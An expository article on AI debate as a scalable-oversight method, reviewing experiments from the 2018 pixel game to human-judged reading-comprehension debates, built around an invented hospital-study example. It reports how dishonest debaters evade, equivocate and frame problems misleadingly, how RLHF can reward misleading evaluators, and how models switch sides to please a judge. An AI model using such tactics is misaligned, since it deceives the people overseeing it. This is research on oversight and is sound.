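# Debate between AI systems as a way for non-experts to judge proposals they cannot check

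## The problem of judging proposals one cannot check, and the idea of debate

AI debate is a method for helping people, or weaker AI models, reach sound judgments on questions they could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each system is rewarded for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems on work that exceeds the supervisor's own ability.

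Suppose a regional health authority asks an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) whether a home-visit programme for elderly patients keeps them out of hospital. A day later the agent delivers 140 pages and four thousand lines of code. It has merged records from eleven hospitals, dropped one hospital as unreliable, fitted several dozen statistical models, and concluded that the programme cuts admissions by 12 percent. The official who commissioned the work, its principal, has to accept or reject the study. She can follow the summary but cannot go through the code line by line, and even if she could, she might not know whether dropping that hospital was a sensible precaution or the step that produced the result.

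Mathematicians faced a large version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad release of results from an unreleased model. The release held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Somebody has to read the text to check the rest.

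Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. None of the withdrawn three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI credited an internal audit with catching the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credited outside experts. Checking manuscripts by reading them is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal check. Another senior mathematician opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and could make no sense of it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest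 results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

Mathematics is easier to check because Lean can verify formal proofs. For the hospital study, a computer can confirm that the code runs and reproduces the tables, but no program can certify that the agent had good reason to leave a hospital out.

### Why approval is a weak training signal

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate what she wants. For others, she cannot perform the task but recognises success when she sees it, as with a robot doing a backflip. For harder tasks still, she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after someone explains it to her, so her approval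 starts to fail as a training signal.

Let *a* be the chance that the official approves a sound study, and *b* the chance that she approves a flawed one. Training on her approval favours sound studies only to the extent that *a* exceeds *b*. If she cannot see the flaw and the studies don't differ in any other way, *a* equals *b*, and her approval carries no information about which study is sound. *b* can also exceed *a*. A sound study of the home visits might conclude that the data do not settle the question, while a study that drops a hospital with inconvenient results reports a clean effect with a narrow margin of error. If she prefers the second study, training on her approval teaches the agent to drop such hospitals. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a late-2024 talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says it is well documented that RLHF can reward models for misleading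 their evaluators, but names no particular study.

One obvious solution is to have another AI point out flaws. But the criticism may itself be wrong, or true but trivial, and the official is no better able to judge the criticism than to judge the study. So the agent should be able to answer the critic, and the critic should be able to reply. Continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

### The game

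The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge, roughly, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. When a document is too long for the judge, they let the debaters reveal small parts of it during the debate. In the health authority's case, the question would be whether to accept the study. The debater arguing against it might say that the code discards patients who died within ninety days of the first visit, and show the twelve lines that do this. Its opponent might reply that a later table counts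 those deaths separately and that the conclusion still holds, and show the table. The official then has to judge only the twelve lines and the table.

The idea is that a short debate can tell the judge something about all 140 pages because a single line of argument, if two strong opponents chose each step, is evidence about the lines they passed over. The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after each statement and been wrong, so her confidence is no reason to stop. The debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change her mind. If Alice abandons Alaska for Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient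 answer to Alaska. The debaters do not have to list every consideration about every destination. In the same way, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess one move by a champion program, but she can watch two copies of the program play the game out and count the score. Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play and an idealised judge, debate can settle far harder problems than the judge could check from an answer alone.

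In a debate, one side can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose what the other is hiding. This is the paper's defence against the worry, acknowledged in a section heading, that rewarding a machine for being convincing could encourage deception. Rewarding both debaters for honesty instead would require a definition of honesty in advance, which nobody has, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

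Irving and colleagues meant the game mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once the debaters have learned from many verdicts, a user can take the opening answer and skip the argument. Since human time is expensive, most verdicts during training could come from a model that predicts what a human judge would decide. The official can instead stage a debate about the study on her desk and rely on its verdict.

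The word "debate" also covers methods in which several copies of a model discuss a question, revise their answers and settle on one by agreement or by vote. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mentions a 2023 paper in which copies that converged on an answer became more accurate. These methods have no judge, and no copy gains by exposing an error. If the health authority ran five copies of its agent and four endorsed the study, the official would learn that most of them agree, but they might agree because they share a blind spot. Two debaters built from one model can also share a blind spot, but at least one of them would gain by finding the error and getting the official to see it.

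### The bet underneath

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim, which could hold in one setting and fail in another. The reasoning is that a false answer has to be consistent with everything the judge might come to see, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the opponent can always find one and get the judge to recognise it, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. Honesty is then an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense, meaning that neither debater gains by switching to lies if the other stays honest.

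"AI safety via debate" describes an informal test of the idea with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. In one example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed a dog, has to call it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which narrows the dispute towards one pixel that can settle it. The paper reports that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game, though it includes no formal trial. It also concedes that a person could accept this result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions.

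The bet is less likely to hold for the hospital study than for a photograph. The opponent has to find the flaw in four thousand lines of code and then show it in a way the official can recognise. If the objection depends on a statistical convention she never learned, a correct refutation will look to her like one more assertion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised similar doubts within months of the proposal, about whether the assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) built a formal model of debate to study the question in its title.

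### The pixel experiment

The only machine experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one had to defend the true digit while the other defended a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, which they could choose but not misreport, until the judge had seen four or six.

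| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the right-hand column, the liar names a false digit before the first move, and the judge compares only the two named digits. An image counts as a success only if the honest debater beats all nine possible lies. In the column beside it, the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

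The often-repeated rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, cited by Quanta Magazine among others, overstates what the debate over pixels achieved. The classifier chooses among ten digits when it sees random pixels, but between only two when the liar has to commit to a digit in advance. The honest debater then also knows which single rival its pixels have to rule out. The version without commitment is a fairer comparison because all ten digits remain possible, and there the gain is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the rise comes from the commitment. Turn order also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest side won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar did.

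Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules of their game were the cause. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels.

This experiment illustrates the idea of debate but provides little evidence about debate between language models. It involved no human judge and no language. The debaters were not trained, and a search program chose their moves by simulating ten thousand continuations before each one. The program had full access to the judge, so it could test how the judge would react to any set of pixels. The official will instead hear sentences, some of them possibly false, from models that have to guess how she will respond. Irving and colleagues also deliberately withheld information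 from the judge. This was a stand-in for debaters who reason better than the judge, because most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people.

### Judges, baselines and settings

In a debate experiment, the judge is the human or weaker model that reads the arguments and decides. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer, so experimenters can measure it only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. The hospital study has no answer key. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers pick questions that experts can answer, give them to a non-expert judge, and see whether debate raises the non-expert to the experts' level. If it does, they take that as evidence that debate could also raise experts above their own level, though this is an extrapolation.

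An accuracy figure also has to be compared with a baseline. In direct judgment, the judge answers without hearing any argument. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the talk's version, the adviser is equally likely to have to defend the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer scores 50%. Consultancy is the experimental stand-in for RLHF. It also describes the official's position before any debate fairly well, since she has only one agent and its case for its own study.

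Calibration is separate from accuracy. A judge is calibrated if her confidence matches her record, so that about 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence turn out right. An official who feels doubtful in the cases she gets wrong can withhold approval or pay for an outside statistician, while an equally accurate official who always feels certain will approve the bad proposals she mistakes for good ones.

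Experimenters also have to decide what advantage the debaters have over the judge. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters have read a source that the judge has not, often a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and they can support their claims with verified quotations. In a visible-task setting, the judge sees the whole task, such as a science exam question, but is less able than the debaters. Irving told Quanta Magazine that researchers still have to ask along which dimension the debaters know more, because knowing a text is a different advantage from reasoning well or knowing how to wire a house. The official has every page of the study, so hers is technically a visible task, but she will read only a fraction of it and depend on the debaters to point her to the rest. The difference between the settings matters to her because *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate beat consultancy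 when the judges had not read the text, but had yet to show a clear benefit when a weaker model judged exam questions.

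## Choosing the debate's rules and the comparison it must beat

The debate needs a claim and a rival claim, exactly one of which is true. For the hospital study, the claim might be that no error or unjustified choice in it is big enough to overturn the finding that home visits reduce admissions, and the rival claim that at least one is. "Should the authority approve this study?" is a poor question because two debaters could disagree about approval while both told the truth. The official could sensibly reject a sound study because the programme costs too much, or accept a flawed one because the flaw is trivial.

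Experimenters rarely face this problem, because they start from exam questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, paired the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen wrong one. If the official similarly set "12 percent" against "5 percent", the true figure might be zero, and she could not learn that from either verdict. Her own pair covers every case, but it burdens the two sides unevenly, because the attacker needs only one serious error while the defender has to vouch for all four thousand lines. She can even this out by making the attacker name its error in the opening statement and say what the result would be without it. The two sides then dispute a claim such as "with the dropped hospital put back, the effect disappears", which is narrow enough to debate.

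### Who chooses the sides

With assigned sides, the experimenter tells each speaker which answer to defend. Right and wrong answers then get equally many advocates, which makes scores easy to compare. With open sides, the speaker chooses. Kenton and colleagues call a debate open when one debater picks an answer and the other automatically gets the opposite one. The health authority's situation is closer to open debate, since its agent has already chosen a conclusion and the official only has to find an opponent to argue against it.

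A debater may choose a side it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, to four language models. They kept the 145 on which every model held its position when they reworded the question. They then described to a model a judge whose character clashed with its position, told it that it would have to persuade that judge, and let it choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description. If the agent has picked up that the official hopes the programme works, it may base its conclusion as much on her hopes as on the hospital records.

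All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they had earlier said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for Irving and colleagues' bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is thin. The questions had no correct answers, so nobody could measure whether the judge, a weaker language model, got more of them right. The judge also chose the same side in about 85% of the trials of a given question, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters shared the judge's leanings, as models with similar training might, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for what the judge already thought.

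When another model compared individual arguments without being told what the debater believed, it rated those written against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The official therefore shouldn't expect to recognise the debater with the bad case by how well it writes.

Assigning sides has a related weakness. Developers have trained the models in these experiments towards honesty, which Kenton and colleagues note may handicap a debater assigned the false answer. Debate could therefore look better in these experiments than it would with models trained to win from either side.

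### Who speaks when

In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying. This makes the exchange more direct, but the first speaker cannot rebut the second speaker's final argument. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write at once and see only the arguments from earlier rounds. They must therefore wait a round to answer an objection, and neither can reply to the other's final statement.

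Two experiments on whether order matters got different results, but they measured different things. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats. They randomised which side held the true answer, so an advantage for the second speaker would help honest debaters about as often as it hurt them, and average accuracy could stay the same. Carro and colleagues counted wins by speaking position, which would reveal such an advantage. They had four models debate one another in every combination, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. Their questions were also matters of opinion, on which speaking last may matter more.

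An order effect may cancel out when a researcher averages over a thousand questions. The official has one study and one debate, and if she would have sided with whoever spoke last, she learns nothing about the study from her verdict. Simultaneous turns are safer for her. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses them for this reason.

Even then, one debater's text has to come first on the page. Model judges often favour an answer because of its position, and Kenton and colleagues saw this more in debates than in their other formats. They conclude that randomising the position is enough, but this again holds only for averages over many debates. For a single simultaneous debate, the authority can give the transcript to several judges, swap the debaters' order for half of them, and discount a verdict that depends on the order. This doesn't work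 for a sequential debate, because some replies would come before the arguments they answer.

### Two answers, or an answer and a critic

When two debaters defend rival answers, each has to build a case as well as attack one. In a proposer-critic debate, one model offers a solution and another assesses or attacks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses this format, with further speeches from both sides after the critic's opening. This format suits the hospital study because the authority has only one study to assess, and commissioning a rival one would double the work. However, the proposer has already decided how to divide up the problem, and a critic who only criticizes the parts may never question the division. The official can also ask the critic to build its own case, for example by estimating the effect with every hospital included.

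### Quotations, length and the judge's questions

Debaters who know a document better than the judge can misquote it. In the hidden-text experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a tool checked whether each quoted passage appeared in the source and showed the result to both the debaters and the judge. This rules out invented quotations with almost no effort from the judge, but not selective ones. The twelve lines that discard patients who died early would pass the check even if a later table counts those patients, so the opponent still has to supply the missing context. The authority could extend the idea to numbers by letting either side demand that a program rerun a stated calculation.

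Length limits make debaters choose their best points and limit the judge's work. These limits vary widely. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of about 200 words, while Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, limited a whole argument to 250 characters. More rounds do not necessarily help. When Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly, though none of their debaters had been trained in a way that might have taught them to use the later rounds. In a debate about a 140-page study, a single round would give the defence no chance to produce the table that rebuts the attack.

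The judge might also ask questions. Kenton and colleagues left this out of their debates because earlier experiments had found that it didn't improve on ordinary debate, with either human or model judges. They did let the judge question the single adviser in consultancy, where there was no opponent to do so. An opponent who knows the code will usually think of a better question than the official can. But the official knows things the debaters may not, such as what the authority plans to do with the result, and asking a question is the easiest way to bring them up.

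### What went wrong with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues used people as stand-ins for expert AI systems. They debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes' reading. Free-form debates weren't reliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. This finding comes from the team's own experience of playing and watching debates, mostly in-house, rather than from measured accuracy. Their account is still useful to anyone writing rules because it describes how dishonest debaters avoided being caught.

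Evasion was the most basic problem. Asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, one dishonest debater professed not to know what "density varying" meant and put a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections had received an answer. The team responded with a structure that narrows the dispute round by round, a form of recursive debate:

1. Each debater simultaneously gives an argument made of two to four sub-claims.
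2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each either concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a preset depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is better with the objection added or without it. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

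A debater can no longer win by repeating its most attractive point, because the verdict depends on one narrow claim. As a worst case, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Misleading framing was harder to spot. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way and then say only true things within that breakdown. In the hospital debate, the defence could accurately describe how well the statistical model fits the ten remaining hospitals and never mention the eleventh. An honest debater who could only attack such a case did worse than one who could also present its own. The rules therefore require both sides to build an argument and attack the other's, with both moving at the same time.

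While preparing the dishonest case, the team sometimes realised that the question was underspecified and that a reasonable person could defend the "wrong" answer. They hoped to fix this by changing the question's set-up. They also avoided questions whose answers the experts knew only from observation, after trying one about slinkies (coiled spring toys), whose behaviour is plain on video but which none of them could easily explain. In the health authority's case, somebody has to decide before the debate whether a same-day discharge counts as an admission and how many months the question covers. Otherwise the losing side can claim it was answering a different question.

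Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. She can then treat any claim that neither debater disputes as true, and look for a lie instead of weighing two long cases. This rule is defensible in a training game, because if an honest player beats every dishonest one under such judging, honesty is the best way to play, however the judge handles two liars. The team did worry that models that start out partly dishonest might get no reward for becoming slightly more honest. The assumption is much riskier for an official who means to act on the verdict. If both debaters wrongly believe that the dropped hospital's records were corrupt, their agreement will lead her to believe it too.

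### Cross-examination

Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity worse. When debaters take one sub-claim from a long argument and state it in 250 characters, its words lose the context that fixed their meaning, so a dishonest debater can shift between meanings as needed.

One example from the physics debates is an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side. "The iceberg's displacement" can mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, which increases, or by the ice and air together, which doesn't. The dishonest debater claims to have meant the ice alone when challenged on whether displacement increases, and the total when challenged on whether water spills over. The two claims are true only under different meanings of "displacement".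 An honest debater can try to explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably within the space allowed.

Their remedy is to let the honest debater question a copy of its opponent as it was just after making the claim. The copy has no information about which half of the argument the honest debater will attack. The honest debater asks it whether "displacement" covers the air. If the copy answers "ice only", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchange that a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning itself takes none of her time. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each, and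 a debater may ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show.

With AI debaters, the organiser can easily make the copy by running the same model on the transcript up to the earlier point. For example, if the defence says that the dropped hospital's records were "unreliable", it could mean that they were incomplete, which is true but also applies to two hospitals the study kept. It could also mean that the records were wrong about who was admitted, which would justify leaving the hospital out but has no support in the data. The opponent asks a copy of the defence which meaning was intended. The copy answers from a transcript that doesn't yet show whether the opponent will next attack the evidence for unreliability or the decision to drop the hospital.

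When the debaters are people, the organisers have to improvise. In one proposed version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room, returns to read only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question as the debater. The other team wins if it can tell the two answers apart. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version.

Cross-examination is also worth taking seriously because, in the idealised model, it extends what debate can settle from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, a class believed to be much larger. Suppose the dispute is about a very long computation, and even one intermediate state is too big for the judge to read. A liar can describe each state vaguely, so that the honest side can't tell which half of the computation contains the false step. Cross-examination lets the honest side ask copies of the liar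 for any single digit of any state, which commits the liar to one version of the whole computation without the judge ever reading it.

The result assumes that each debater knows everything its opponent knows. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the rule gives debaters odd incentives, since a dishonest debater does best if its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies can. They thought the resulting game might have no stable solution. An evasive debater might still avoid saying anything specific enough to quote, although it would then have trouble making a positive case. They had no fix for an argument so long or confusing that neither debater could find the flaw in it.

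### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Whatever rules the official chooses, she wants to know whether the debate works better than something simpler. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares judges who answer alone, see only the proposer's answer, see that answer with the critic's opening assessment, question or hear out a single adviser, or read the full debate. Comparing conditions that differ by one element shows where a gain comes from. If judges do as well with the critic's opening assessment as with the full debate, the later speeches have added nothing, and if they do as well with only the proposer's answer, the critic has added nothing either.

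Most experiments give the most weight to comparing debate with consultancy, usually with the adviser assigned the right answer on half the questions and a wrong one on the rest. Kenton and colleagues say that this even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. An adviser who must lie on half the questions is far less useful than one who is merely fallible.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how often her adviser is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that she reaches the right verdict 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, her accuracy is 0.90 × *p* + 0.55 × (1 − *p*).

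- With an adviser that is right half the time, her accuracy is 45% + 27.5% = 72.5%.
- With an adviser that is right nine times in ten, it is 81% + 5.5% = 86.5%.

With equally skilled judges, a debate in which judges score 80% beats the first adviser by 7.5 points and loses to the second by 6.5. The two methods score the same when the adviser is right about 71% of the time, so readers told that "debate beat consultancy" need to know how often the adviser was right.

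In a reply to Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers who had used the even split explains that they wanted to measure how much information each method adds. If the adviser is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, without supervising anything, and differences between methods become hard to see. Starting both methods at 50% makes an effect easier to spot. He adds that he never meant the even split as a way of getting answers in practice.

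Roger's alternative is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. He has in mind an adviser that may be scheming, and he trains it to make a case the judge finds convincing. If the truth is easier to argue for, an adviser optimized only to convince the judge will tell the truth. After training, the user takes the answer the adviser picks.

Roger argues that an adviser that has learned from many verdicts can even beat debate. If true answers are only a little more convincing on average and chance decides most individual exchanges, a debate on any one question is close to a coin flip. The adviser has learned that the true answer wins more often, so it picks that answer every time. The argument assumes that the adviser can't predict the chance element and that an argument is equally convincing with or without a rival beside it. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat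 unrealistic.

A critic in the replies attacks the second of them. He says he can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who hears only one may accept it. A non-expert who hears both can compare them and accept at most one. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones when nobody answers them, an adviser free to choose between them has no reason to choose the truth. So the disagreement is over how much more convincing a true argument is than a false one when each is heard alone, and that will vary with the subject and the judge. Most people would probably spot a bad argument about the location of a city more easily than one about hospital statistics.

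The researcher who defended the even split also argues that open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its side, should be compared with debate in which the debater chooses too. Comparing it with assigned debate lets only consultancy benefit from the model's own knowledge.

### Judges who simply defer

In the invented example, the judge who listens to the better adviser scores 86.5%, which is less than the 90% she would get by accepting everything it says. Accuracy alone would tell her to stop judging. Over a thousand studies, of which 900 are sound, the figures look like this, if the debate is equally accurate on sound and flawed studies:

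| Invented example | Sound studies rejected (of 900) | Flawed studies approved (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Listen to the adviser | 90 | 45 | 86.5% |
| Debate | 180 | 20 | 80% |

The most accurate method catches no errors. Debate is the least accurate and lets through the fewest flawed studies, but it wrongly rejects 180 others. Real figures would be less clear-cut, because an adviser that chooses its own answers tends to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge is also weaker. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why their judges did worse against advisers that had chosen a wrong answer than against advisers assigned one.

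Deference can also look like good oversight in an experiment. Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), found that people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and they credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On exam questions from many subjects, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, with an average of 4.5 human turns against 5.6, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Difficulty could explain some of the pattern, since people talk longer about harder questions, but even then there is little evidence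 that the questioning helped. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read and so knew little about.

A made-up example shows how this strategy can raise accuracy without the person checking any of the model's answers. A person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 70% on average. A model also scores 70%, and it is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she scores 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, which is higher than either scores alone.

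The gain depends entirely on the questions she can answer herself. As models improve and people give them harder work, fewer such questions remain, until she is copying all of the model's answers. Her score may then be very high because the model's score is high, but she will miss every error it makes. The official is already near that point with the hospital study. If she approves the parts she understands and trusts the agent on the code, she leaves the dropped hospital unexamined.

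Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which the model chose its answers. In the smaller one, 192 people could chat with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Half had only the chat and scored 69%. The other half also read one argument for each answer, in effect a one-round debate, and scored 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's score. In the larger one, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about twenty minutes per question checking online. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written for each question. Those with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the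 time.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These results show that non-experts who diligently check each question for twenty minutes may be no more accurate than they would be with blind trust. The models are old, though, and the results don't count against debate over several rounds, which Recchia and colleagues did not test. They recommend open consultancy as a baseline for oversight experiments. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a frontier model free to choose its own answer.

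## Experiments in which only the debaters have read the text

Most of the evidence in debate's favour comes from hidden-text experiments, and most of those use a single collection of reading questions. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts of up to 6,000 words, mainly old science fiction stories, and write multiple-choice questions about them. One group of readers answered with no time limit and confirmed that each question had a single right answer. Another group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then five seconds to choose an answer. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions. New readers who took their time got 89% of a sample of the hard questions right by majority vote.

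Debate researchers usually cut each question's four possible answers to two, the right one and a tempting wrong one. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver them unharmed, but to its masters in one and to bounty hunters in the other. A debater defending the bounty hunter answer can quote the ship's fear of displeasing its masters and add that bounty hunters would want undamaged captives. A judge who hasn't read the story can rely only on what the debaters tell and show her.

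### Written arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a minimal form of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelancers wrote arguments of at most 500 characters for the answers they were assigned, and picked one to three passages to support each argument. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story during that time, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in full.

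With only the story, the judges got between 63% and 70% of questions right, depending on how the team had picked the wrong answer. When they also had the writers' chosen passages, they got 72% to 74% right. When they had the arguments as well, they got 68% to 72% right. So the passages helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm.

Parrish and colleagues suggested several reasons. The two arguments were independent, so neither exposed the other's weak points. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them. The time limit might also have been too tight, although varying it between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot made almost no difference.

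In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) commissioned a rebuttal to each argument and gave sixteen judges, the better half of a larger pool, up to five minutes per judgment. With arguments and rebuttals, judges were right on 72.2% of questions, wrong on 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without them, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. When the rewards were changed so that it paid to abstain below 75% confidence, judges were right on 64.7% of questions with the arguments and 66.7% without. Arguments made no statistically significant difference under either set of rewards.

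These results are weaker evidence against debate than the titles suggest, because the judges in the comparison condition were also given the passages that the advocates chose. If a debate helps mainly by finding the relevant passages in a long story, the judges had that help with or without the arguments. The exchange was also limited, since judges could not ask for anything and advocates could not answer rebuttals to their arguments.

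### Skilled debaters and a judge without the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story at all and used more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included twelve members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 for verified quotations. After every round, the judge could ask questions, stated how likely she thought each answer was, and decided whether to continue. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space.

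Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect method would reach about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable. The ten-point gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a rough calculation from the number of sessions puts the true gap between about zero and about 20 points. The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after it started collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed in that time. Partial controls supported the result, but the comparison was not cleanly randomised.

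The difference in calibration may matter more to the official. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. One who says 95% scores about −0.07 if she is right and −4.3 if she is wrong, so one confident error cancels the gain from three or four confident successes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89 and judges of human consultancies −1.24. The consultancy judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start, even though they favoured the right answer 74% of the time in the end. They talked for longer and were too often confident when they were wrong.

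Judges were still overconfident after debate. Those who ended a human debate at least 95% sure of their answer were right 88% of the time.

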